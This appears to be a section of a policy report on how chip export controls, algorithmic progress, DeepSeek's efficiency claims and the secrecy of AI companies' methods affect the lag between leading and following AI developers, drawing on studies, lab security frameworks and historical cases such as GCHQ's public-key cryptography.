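Company accounts give some idea of how much compute spending goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs of released models made up about 10% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

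| Company | R&D spending on compute, about one year | Spent on anything but final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | about $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | about $190 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | about $110 million |

OpenAI therefore spent between 24 and 41 times as much on exploration as either Chinese company. In theory, followers can skip some exploration because the leader has already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits that theory, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu say that three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, both followers spent most of their research compute on exploration, which suggests that good methods take a lot of compute to find.

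Barnett lists other limits of his study. He left out closed models and methods used after initial training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Not every paper reports its hardware, and developers tend to cite their own colleagues. His count also gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the progress or very little of it.

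The main objection to Barnett's conclusion is that a discovery made with little compute may depend on knowledge from runs that used much more. He counted only the paper that introduced each method, not the earlier work it built on or, in most cases, the later work that showed it still worked in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem with all estimates of the returns to AI research. Compute and software improved together, so an estimate may attribute to researchers gains that more compute produced or made possible.

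One example from the table of innovations is the rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Researchers at OpenAI published a version in 2020 that gave too little to data, partly because they had worked it out on small models. The Chinchilla study corrected it two years later with experiments that used 10^23 operations, far above the GPT-2 cap. The two rules work about equally well at small scale, so a researcher limited to small runs could have kept using the wrong one without noticing.

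Small tests can also make good methods look bad. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several known methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. On the smaller model, a technique called sparse attention needed about twice the baseline's compute to reach the same result. On the larger one, it needed nearly the same amount as the baseline. A researcher who saw only the first result would have dropped the technique. Even the larger model was too small for sparse attention to beat the baseline, so the experiment shows that the technique improves with scale but not how much it eventually helps.

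Barnett has since put more weight on algorithms as a problem for governments. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he says that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well as on compute. This is consistent with his earlier result, since limits on research would hardly be necessary if a chip shortage were enough to restrain AI.

### Gains that grow with scale

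Using little compute to find a method is less useful if the method helps only in large models. Section 2's threefold yearly rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations produced this gain. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. All the innovations they tested, together with published estimates for others, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

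They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended the trend to about 10^22 operations, which they take as the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to an early form of the Transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction. Everything else they counted multiplies the gain by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold.

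The two changes that depend on size make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, roughly where the experiments began, the decade's algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over the same time. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from the same ideas.

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget was several orders of magnitude larger than any experiment used. Better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, and the analysis ends before reasoning models appeared. The estimate also falls short of the 22,000 figure by a factor of 6.5, which better data, among other things, could explain.

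Barnett's results are compatible with these. The Transformer was one of the discoveries in his catalogue that needed the least computing power, and it is by far the most important of the gains that grow with scale. A shortage of chips would not have prevented anyone from inventing it, but would have kept them from getting most of the benefit.

In the team's extrapolation, the gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year while compute grows about fourfold. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute gets a gain about 2.6 times smaller from the same switch. But both sides made that switch years ago. For a forecast of the lag, the question is how much better today's methods are than last year's *at the follower's scale*. If m is that yearly improvement and c is the yearly growth in the leader's compute, then

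> lag in years = ln R / (ln c + ln m)

Section 2 in effect set m to 3, the full measured rate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps compute growth at fivefold a year and varies the share of that progress (on a logarithmic scale) that works at the follower's size.

| Share of algorithmic progress that works at the follower's scale | m | Lag if R = 16 | Added by quartering the follower's compute |
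|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 12.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Half | 1.7 | 15.4 months | 7.7 months |
| None | 1 | 20.7 months | 10.3 months |

The more algorithmic gains depend on scale, the more chip controls delay the follower. The bottom row does not fit the evidence well. The true lag at the end of 2026 is probably around nine months, and the compute needed to match an existing score has been falling much faster than threefold a year. Distillation explains some of that fall, but it would have to explain nearly all of it if recent methods were useless to smaller developers. An outcome between the first two rows seems most likely.

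Some methods help at any model size. Sanderson and colleagues found that three of these methods together made their smaller model 3.5 times as efficient, and they argue that progress would continue even if the world's compute stopped growing. But the same three methods made their model of twice that size only 1.8 times as efficient, so their value at the frontier is uncertain too.

Test scores can hide how far a shortage of compute has set a developer back. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the score of a developer on a fixed budget eventually converges with that of a developer whose budget grows exponentially. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may last forever. They estimate that halving a model's error rate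 takes about 90 times as much training compute. A follower that scores 95% on a test when the leader scores 97.5% has twice the leader's error rate, so it may look level and still be far behind.

### Replacing chips with researchers

A developer short of chips could hire more researchers to design and choose experiments carefully. Economists measure how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the work. When σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

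Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more chips, but the estimate is also relevant to export controls. They measured how much the companies shifted towards using more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

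The first version of the model gives σ = 2.58, and the second gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Suppose compute and researchers carry equal weight and a developer loses three-quarters of its research compute. With σ = 2.58, its effective research effort falls by about 42%, and roughly doubling the staff restores it. With σ = 0, effort falls by 75%, and hiring more researchers doesn't help.

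The two versions disagree because they define the compute input differently. The first uses raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to researchers. Companies bought far more of it per employee, so they appear to have substituted compute for researchers. The second uses the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. On this reading, companies bought more compute because their experiments required it, and it did not substitute for researchers.

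The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, but that number is the input the second version is about. The first version's result depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements.

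In the second version, a shortage of chips hurts most if the follower tries to match the leader's model size. A developer with a quarter of the compute can run as many large experiments as before if it also trains models a quarter of the size, but it must cut experiments by three-quarters or more if it keeps training full-sized models. This may be one reason to expect developers with less compute to specialise in smaller, cheaper models.

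Research labour also depends on chips more than it did in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the compute that runs AI models as an input to algorithmic research, alongside the compute for experiments. A developer short of chips can hire human researchers with money alone, but it needs more of those chips to run AI agents. So as AI does more of the research, followers are less able to make up for scarce compute with labour.

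### DeepSeek and the claim that scarcity breeds efficiency

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that innovated because it lacked chips. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Epoch AI suggests a plausible mechanism: developers short of compute have more reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of it, while a company with much larger training runs loses more when such a method fails.

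DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, or piece of text. In this mixture-of-experts design, a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents a new way to spread work evenly among those parts. It also describes training the model to predict several tokens at once, and an attention method from V2 that reduces the memory needed to run the model.

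Much of DeepSeek's work refined existing methods. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), Google had already used mixture-of-experts Transformers for translation in 2020. In Barnett's catalogue, DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations in V3 and took the other 12 from elsewhere. All five needed more compute than the GPT-2 cap would allow. The published experiments for these five used about a sixth as much compute as V3's final run, so even the best-known case of cheap innovation depended on a good supply of chips.

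DeepSeek's R1 contributed a training method. OpenAI had already shown with its o1 model that reasoning could be trained, but it had published little about how. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, giving it no worked examples and rewarding correct answers in the right format. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, the company therefore alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples.

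#### The quoted cost and the chips

V3's final training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the cost at about $5.5 million, or $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and that preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. At the same price, this additional work cost about $295,000, far less than V3's final training.

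These figures exclude salaries, the cost of any chips bought outright, and the experiments that led to the final runs. For R1, those experiments included trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s. If the final run took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at Z.ai or MiniMax, the total compute cost of V3 was between $24 million and $45 million. That is several times the widely quoted figure, but still about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

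Most of V3's efficiency advantage over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B may come from its mixture-of-experts design, which Meta could also have chosen. Sanderson and colleagues note that Llama took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many chip-hours as V3, and did no better. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also eleven times as many as V3 uses. Epoch AI speculates that R1 used about a tenth as much compute as o1, and calls many claims about R1's cheapness overstated.

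The H800 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 fell short of the H100 mainly in their connections to other chips. V3 therefore shows what good engineers can do with a large cluster of slightly weaker chips, but it is little evidence of how they would manage with a small cluster. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

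#### The later models

DeepSeek's models have not clearly moved closer to the frontier, as they should have if scarcity made the company discover methods faster than its richer rivals. V3.2 was about eight months behind the frontier on Epoch's index in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the strongest V4 model matched leading closed models on many measures of reasoning but trailed them on educational knowledge. The smaller V4 model did much worse on knowledge than the larger one, which DeepSeek expected because models with more parameters retain more facts. Clever training seems to make up for smaller scale more easily in reasoning than in knowledge.

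DeepSeek keeps finding efficiencies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a base model that performs about as well as the larger V4 model from a few months earlier, while using far fewer parameters at a time and much less memory. The company ran the comparison itself and had also trained the new model on more varied data.

Scarcity has probably influenced what DeepSeek works on, since saving memory and getting more from each chip matter more to a company that can't buy chips freely. There is no good evidence that scarcity made its research faster overall. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can use them on many more chips.

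## How long a developer can keep an algorithmic advance to itself

DeepSeek describes its methods in papers that any rival can read. The leading American developers mostly stopped publishing theirs several years ago, and a forecaster needs to know how long followers take to learn them anyway. This delay is part of section 2's lag formula. Each month of complete secrecy added only about 0.4 months to the lag there, so a secret has to last a long time to matter much.

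### How methods get out

Developers publish some of their methods in papers. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines how other organisations built models like GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. Most of the insights they needed were public, and their main obstacles were a shortage of compute and experienced staff. Developers also publish datasets, smaller models and training software, which make the next developer's job easier. *Publication decisions for large language models*, from the same series, found that researchers at leading companies still had a strong incentive to publish training details.

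Developers also reveal advances voluntarily when they release a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can inspect its architecture, although the developer can still keep the mix of training data secret.

Other methods get out without the company's permission. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, and an idea short enough to explain in conversation can leak that way. Buck, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that company researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important leaks. He often hears about one company from friends at another. Theft happens too. In 2024 the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google.

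Finally, rivals can rediscover an advance independently. This becomes much easier once a product shows that something works, because they then know what to look for. They can sometimes also train on the product's outputs, which section 8 covers. Security can slow leaks and theft but not rediscovery, so even a perfectly guarded secret lasts only until someone else finds it.

### Measuring each company's advantage

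Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much companies gain from methods their rivals lack. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it trained on. Then they fitted this equation:

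> ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1, corrected for guessing. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and the company effect measures how much better one company's models do than their compute and date would predict. The remainder is specific to the model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result converts the effect into a multiple of compute. For example, DeepSeek's company effect of 0.28 means it used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers.

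The study found that differences between companies explain 14% of the variation in scores across all the models, and up to 34% in some smaller samples. It also found that compute matters most at the frontier, where it accounts for roughly 80% to 90% of a top model's performance.

Third, methods still make a large difference to efficiency. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of the study's three periods. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Fourth, better methods matter most below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold.

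The table breaks down two changes over the study's period. One is between the best model at the start and the best at the end, and the other is between the first model to score 15% and the smallest that later did so. The figures use the units of the equation's left side, and those for the best model add up to 2.6 rather than 2.5 because of rounding.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
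|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Company methods seem to contribute little at the frontier partly because compute there grew about 5,000-fold, which outweighs every other factor. The small models reached the same score with a fiftieth of the compute, so better methods had to account for the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues suggest that developers may also find it easier to run repeated experiments on small models.

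But a forecaster comparing two rivals on the same date should weigh a company's own methods against the compute gap between the rivals, not against 5,000-fold growth over two years. The gap between leading American and Chinese developers is more like 16-fold. On a logarithmic scale, methods that are four times as efficient would be worth half of that gap, or about six months of lead.

It is unclear whether any frontier company has an advantage that large. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are above those for small developers, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The clearest evidence of secret methods comes from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. In a separate regression on large models from major developers, OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about four times DeepSeek's, but the standard error on OpenAI's estimate is larger than the gap.

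### What the company effect includes

A company effect is anything that makes a company's models score better than their compute predicts. This covers much more than secret algorithms, including tuning models to do well on the test and using better data, such as material written by paid experts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts such data among the important sources of improvement. If a company trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, the study counts only the small model's compute, so the small model looks remarkably efficient. A rival who stole the training code but not the data or the larger model would get only part of the advantage.

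The study estimates a single effect for each company over the whole span, so it can't show how long an advantage lasted. It estimates that shared progress brought a 7.5-fold gain, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the threefold in section 2. But all of that gain came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third.

The sample is another weakness. Only 122 of the 809 models came from the ten major developers, and many of the rest are modified versions of other people's models. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute. Their results hold without those models, but excluding them also removes much of the frontier. They also left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these use when answering. This omission matters because reasoning was probably the most valuable secret of the period.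 When the ten models are included, frontier progress appears to depend somewhat less on scale.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A model's weights are a large file, and a company can keep every copy on a few well-protected servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that some of the most valuable methods are also among the easiest to carry away. For example, someone could give away the central idea of the Transformer in a phone call.

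One paper lists 44 ways to obtain a company's methods, based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. Six of them, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting former employees to talk, are not on RAND's earlier list of ways to steal model weights. The experts worried most about people, especially staff who say too much at conferences or parties. They thought even an amateur could exploit leaked passwords or a careless former employee.

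RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation: dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to those their work requires. A spy or hacker who gets into one compartment learns only part of what the company knows. RAND's report defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker, and illustrates them with a researcher on a data team who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data.

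| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main demands | What the data researcher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Ordinary company security, such as encryption and two-step login | The whole recipe |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis, security training, exit procedures | A summary, if the team leads agree |
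| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff and files, no personal devices | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel |
| 4 | A state agency's 100 people with a year and $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel limits | The same, after two people approve it, with a hidden marker to trace leaks |
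| 5 | A top state's 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion | Isolated buildings, vetted staff who work in one compartment, separate suppliers, no remote work | The same, handed over physically by people she doesn't know |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many frontier developers may already take the measures in the first two levels. Levels 4 and 5 could require years of preparation and government help, and they would slow research (see section 7). Even for level 5, the report claims only that the security measures could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

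The framework doesn't estimate how many more months any level would keep an advance secret. But it explains why chip controls and secrecy reinforce each other. Someone who steals a training recipe still needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, while stolen weights can be run at once.

### Are there secrets worth guarding?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets would probably decide the contest with China. He estimated that these secrets could help American developers as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He guessed that chip controls, by comparison, raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that without better security the key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months.

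His estimate holds only if developers can keep secrets for a very long time. He put algorithmic progress at about 3.2-fold a year, plus further gains that are harder to measure. At 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years and a hundredfold advantage about four. American developers would therefore have to keep two to four years of discoveries secret, and Chinese developers would have to make none of those discoveries themselves. The further gains would shorten those times, but probably not to a few months.

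Buck doubts that frontier AI companies have many important secrets. His main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He concedes that many open-weight models learned from closed models' outputs, so their developers' own methods may be further behind than the models' scores suggest. He also guesses that working inside a frontier company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, but this estimate concerns information that helps make AI safe, and he considers training methods the least important part of it.

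Aschenbrenner's and Buck's views could both explain why the gap between the United States and China has stayed roughly stable since American companies stopped publishing. The secrets may be valuable but leak, or there may not be much to leak. Better security would widen the American lead if valuable secrets are leaking now, but would hardly change it if there are few secrets.

Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in mid-2026, and nothing public shows whether China stole a key breakthrough, since a successful thief would not announce it. But one of his examples of a coming breakthrough was reinforcement learning, which did produce reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built one soon after OpenAI did and published how. This is hard to reconcile with a years-long lead in methods, whether DeepSeek found the method itself or had help.

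### A secret that lasted three years

Public-key cryptography is an example of a discovery that an organisation kept secret for as long as it wanted. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With public-key methods, anyone can encode a message using a key that the recipient publishes, but only the recipient can decode it.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis describes how he and a colleague at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, developed encryption that doesn't require the sender and recipient to share a secret key in advance. Ellis proved in an internal report in January 1970 that such a system was possible, but he couldn't find a practical one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. In Cocks's system, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use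 the product to encode a message, but decoding the message requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from the product.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. They start from a public number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ, both keeping only the remainder after division by a large public number. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, which gives both of them xᵃᵇ (again keeping only the remainder). An eavesdropper can't easily work out this result.

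| Discovery | GCHQ report | First public paper | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970, Ellis | June 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with two primes | November 1973, Cocks | April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | August 1976, Williamson | November 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 3 months |

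The three months in the last row understate GCHQ's lead, because Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says GCHQ released Ellis's account on 1 December 1997, about twenty years after the methods became public. The academics seem to have had no inside help. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the secret work, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to a parallel invention.

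GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof that public-key encryption was possible to Cocks's method for doing it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had a working method ten months after Diffie and Hellman first publicly suggested the idea. This is only one case, but it fits the view that announcing that something is possible gives away much of the secret.

An AI company should expect to keep an algorithmic advance to itself for less than three years. When GCHQ secretly discovered public-key cryptography, it sold no product that could have revealed the discovery, and few academics worked on cryptography. AI developers sell what they build, and thousands of well-funded people at rival companies are working on the same problems. However, the GCHQ case is famous because someone rediscovered the secret. Secrets that no one has found can't be counted, so this case may understate how long an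 advance can stay hidden.

### GPT-3 and reasoning models

GPT-3 is a test case for how long copying takes when the developer publishes the method. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, came 23 months after the paper. Meta spent about $1.7 million on compute for the final training run, compared with OpenAI's $12 million, according to Rethink Priorities.

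DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but until OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, they had not appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models improve. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have built an equally capable model or discovered the scaling rules behind it in about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI seems to have held the paper back for about four months, so roughly 11 months passed between when it could have published and when DeepMind had a better model.

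Reasoning models are a better test of secrecy, because OpenAI never explained how it trained its first one, o1. According to Buck, OpenAI had an early version, called Q*, by November 2023. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 and its training method in January 2025. OpenAI therefore had the advance to itself for around 14 months, at least ten before release and only about four after.

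Copying o1 may have been harder than the four-month gap suggests, since DeepSeek could have started before OpenAI's release. Still, everyone could see from the release that it was worth training models to produce long chains of reasoning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the idea of a reasoning model as an example of something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A small change to the training process that leaves no trace in the product could stay secret for longer.

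A developer often can't tell whether an advance is secret, because other companies may have found it independently even if it never leaked. Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data before DeepMind published it. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about its advance in reasoning.

### A range for forecasts

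A reasonable estimate is that a capable rival will match a major advance about a year after the first developer has it, with a range of 6 to 18 months. Rivals took about 11 months to match GPT-3 and 14 to match reasoning. If an advance shows up in a product, the developer's lead will probably last only three to seven months after release, plus however long the developer held the advance back before that.

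The delay in the lag formula should be shorter than a year, because only part of a leader's progress is secret. If a share f of its progress (on a logarithmic scale) stays secret for T months, then

> effective delay = f × T

The secret-sauce study is a rough guide to f. At the frontier, company effects made up about 30% of the combined gain from shared progress and company effects, and among small efficient models they made up about half. These shares are uncertain because company effects include data and many other factors.

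| Assumption | Share secret | How long secrets last | Effective delay | Added to the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 6 months | 2 months | under 1 month |
| Central | 40% | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| High | 50% | 18 months | 9 months | under 4 months |

The last column uses section 2's central growth rates. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the central estimate rises from 2 months to about 2.5.

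The measured gap between the United States and China already includes the effect of current secrecy, so a forecaster who starts from that gap should add only the effect of any change in secrecy. If better security doubled how long American secrets last, from one year to two, the gap would grow by about two months. Security may not achieve that much, because rivals would keep making their own discoveries.

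American companies probably can't keep secrets from each other for as long as they can from China. Their employees know each other and change jobs, and rival American companies have enough chips to use what they learn quickly. The lower half of the range seems more appropriate for a lead between two companies in San Francisco.

These estimates come from a period when competition pushed developers to release models quickly. Buck expects a company to become more secretive if AI speeds up its research enough to put it well ahead, since it could then use its best models internally and release weaker ones. Rivals would have fewer products to learn from, and the company would make more progress in each month of secrecy than it does now. Long delays between a model's first internal use and its release would be an early sign of this shift toward secrecy.

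## What secrecy costs in research speed

Section 6 estimated how much a developer's secrets add to its lead. But a developer that keeps secrets usually has rivals that do the same, so it loses access to their findings. If this slows the leader as well as the followers, secrecy delays the arrival of advanced AI even while it lengthens the lead.

### Four developers who share all, half or none of their findings

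Suppose four equal developers each complete 12 research projects a year, and each project produces one useful finding. If they publish everything, they can avoid repeating each other's work, and each can use all 48 findings. If they publish nothing, they will often choose the same projects, because the same ideas tend to look promising to everyone. Suppose that, under secrecy, six of each developer's 12 projects are the same for all four, and the other six are unique to that developer.

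| Share of findings published | Projects that repeat a rival's work | Different findings in the whole field | Findings each developer can use | Time needed for a year's progress under full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 of 48 | 48 | 48 | 12 months |
| Half | 9 of 48 | 39 | 30 | 14.2 months |
| None | 18 of 48 | 30 | 12 | 17.2 months |

The last column assumes that 48 findings together triple training efficiency, the yearly rate from section 2, and that each finding multiplies efficiency by the same factor. Because compute grows fivefold a year in every row, a developer with a quarter of the findings still takes less than 1.5 times as long as one with all 48.

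If only one of the four developers stops publishing, it loses nothing. It has its own 12 findings and the 36 from the other three, while they have only the 36 unless they rediscover some of its work. So each developer has a reason to hide its findings, although all of them are slower if they all do. An American company that reads DeepSeek's papers but publishes nothing is in a similar position to the one developer that stopped publishing.

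Secrecy can lengthen a lead just by slowing everyone down. When developers publish half of their findings, effective compute grows about tenfold a year instead of 15-fold. Under section 2's formula, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is then 14.5 months behind instead of 12.3. The leader gains about two months of lead but reaches every capability later than it otherwise would.

The example leaves out some of the ways secrecy slows research. Findings often build on each other, so a developer that misses one may also miss the next. Mistakes also last longer when fewer people can check the work. DeepMind could correct OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and data because OpenAI had published it. Even so, DeepMind may have duplicated work if people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the better rule. Finally, university researchers can't help with problems they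 don't know about.

### Why secrecy might speed research up

The four developers in this example do the same amount of research whether or not they publish, but in reality secrecy may lead developers to do more. If rivals can copy a company's ideas for free, the company earns little from them and has less reason to pay for research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), drawing on economic thinking that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter.

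In the example, this extra incentive would have to be large for secrecy to match full openness. Developers that publish half of their findings would each need to do 60% more research to have as many usable findings as under full openness. Developers that publish nothing would need to do four times as much. Both figures assume that findings rise in proportion to spending, which favors secrecy.

Companies that share their research would still get some rewards from it. Bostrom points out that copying takes time, so the company that has an idea first still gets a head start. Doing original research also keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's research. A company can profit from a published idea if it owns an asset the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company with a new extraction technique profits from its own ore. For an AI developer, that asset is probably its chips.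 Researchers, especially talented young ones, also like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a secretive employer may have more trouble hiring them.

Bostrom thinks a law or norm that pushed every developer to publish could speed research up, or slow it down by weakening everyone's incentives to invest. He thinks one developer that chose to publish more would probably speed the field up, particularly if it worked on theory or on better ways of doing research, because its rivals would still have their usual reasons to invest. But he cites an economic model in which charitable open research can displace more private research than it adds, so even this isn't certain.

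### The short run and the long run

Bostrom argued that publishing existing code and methods spreads them faster in the short run. He expected the effect to be small because developers had already published so much. The leading American developers now publish far less than they did in 2017, so publishing their existing code and methods would probably have a larger effect today.

He expects openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development in the long run, and worries more that it will make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, and more of them will be near the frontier. A leader that needed six months to make its system safe might then lose first place if it took that time. Secrecy makes the race less close, which is one reason someone might favour it even though it slows research.

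Early openness may do little to tighten the final race, because findings published many years before advanced AI arrives will have spread by then anyway. Bostrom notes that a project could start open and become closed later, which is roughly what the leading American developers have done.

Secrecy also affects who is likely to build advanced AI first. If each developer must make every necessary discovery itself, a large group's advantage is more than proportional to its size. Suppose advanced AI requires three discoveries, and a group's small chance of making each one is proportional to its size. A group twice as large as another is then eight times as likely to make all three. If everyone shares the first two discoveries, the larger group is only about twice as likely to make the third. Widespread secrecy should therefore favour companies like Google over start-ups, even if they have the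 same chips.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) measured what happened when the US government made thousands of inventions secret. From July 1940, the patent office could order an applicant not to disclose an invention and withhold the patent for as long as the order lasted. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, on about one in 25 applications, covering technologies such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Applicants could not appeal and, from 1941, risked two years in prison for disclosure. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted nearly all remaining orders at once.

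Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and open patents would mislead. Gross instead used the mass release, which meant that an invention from 1940 could spend five years under a secrecy order, while one from 1945 spent only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field, and checked whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy.

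The orders seem to have kept technology out of public view. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and found that those from secret patents became relatively more common in books and other patents only from 1945, as the orders ended.

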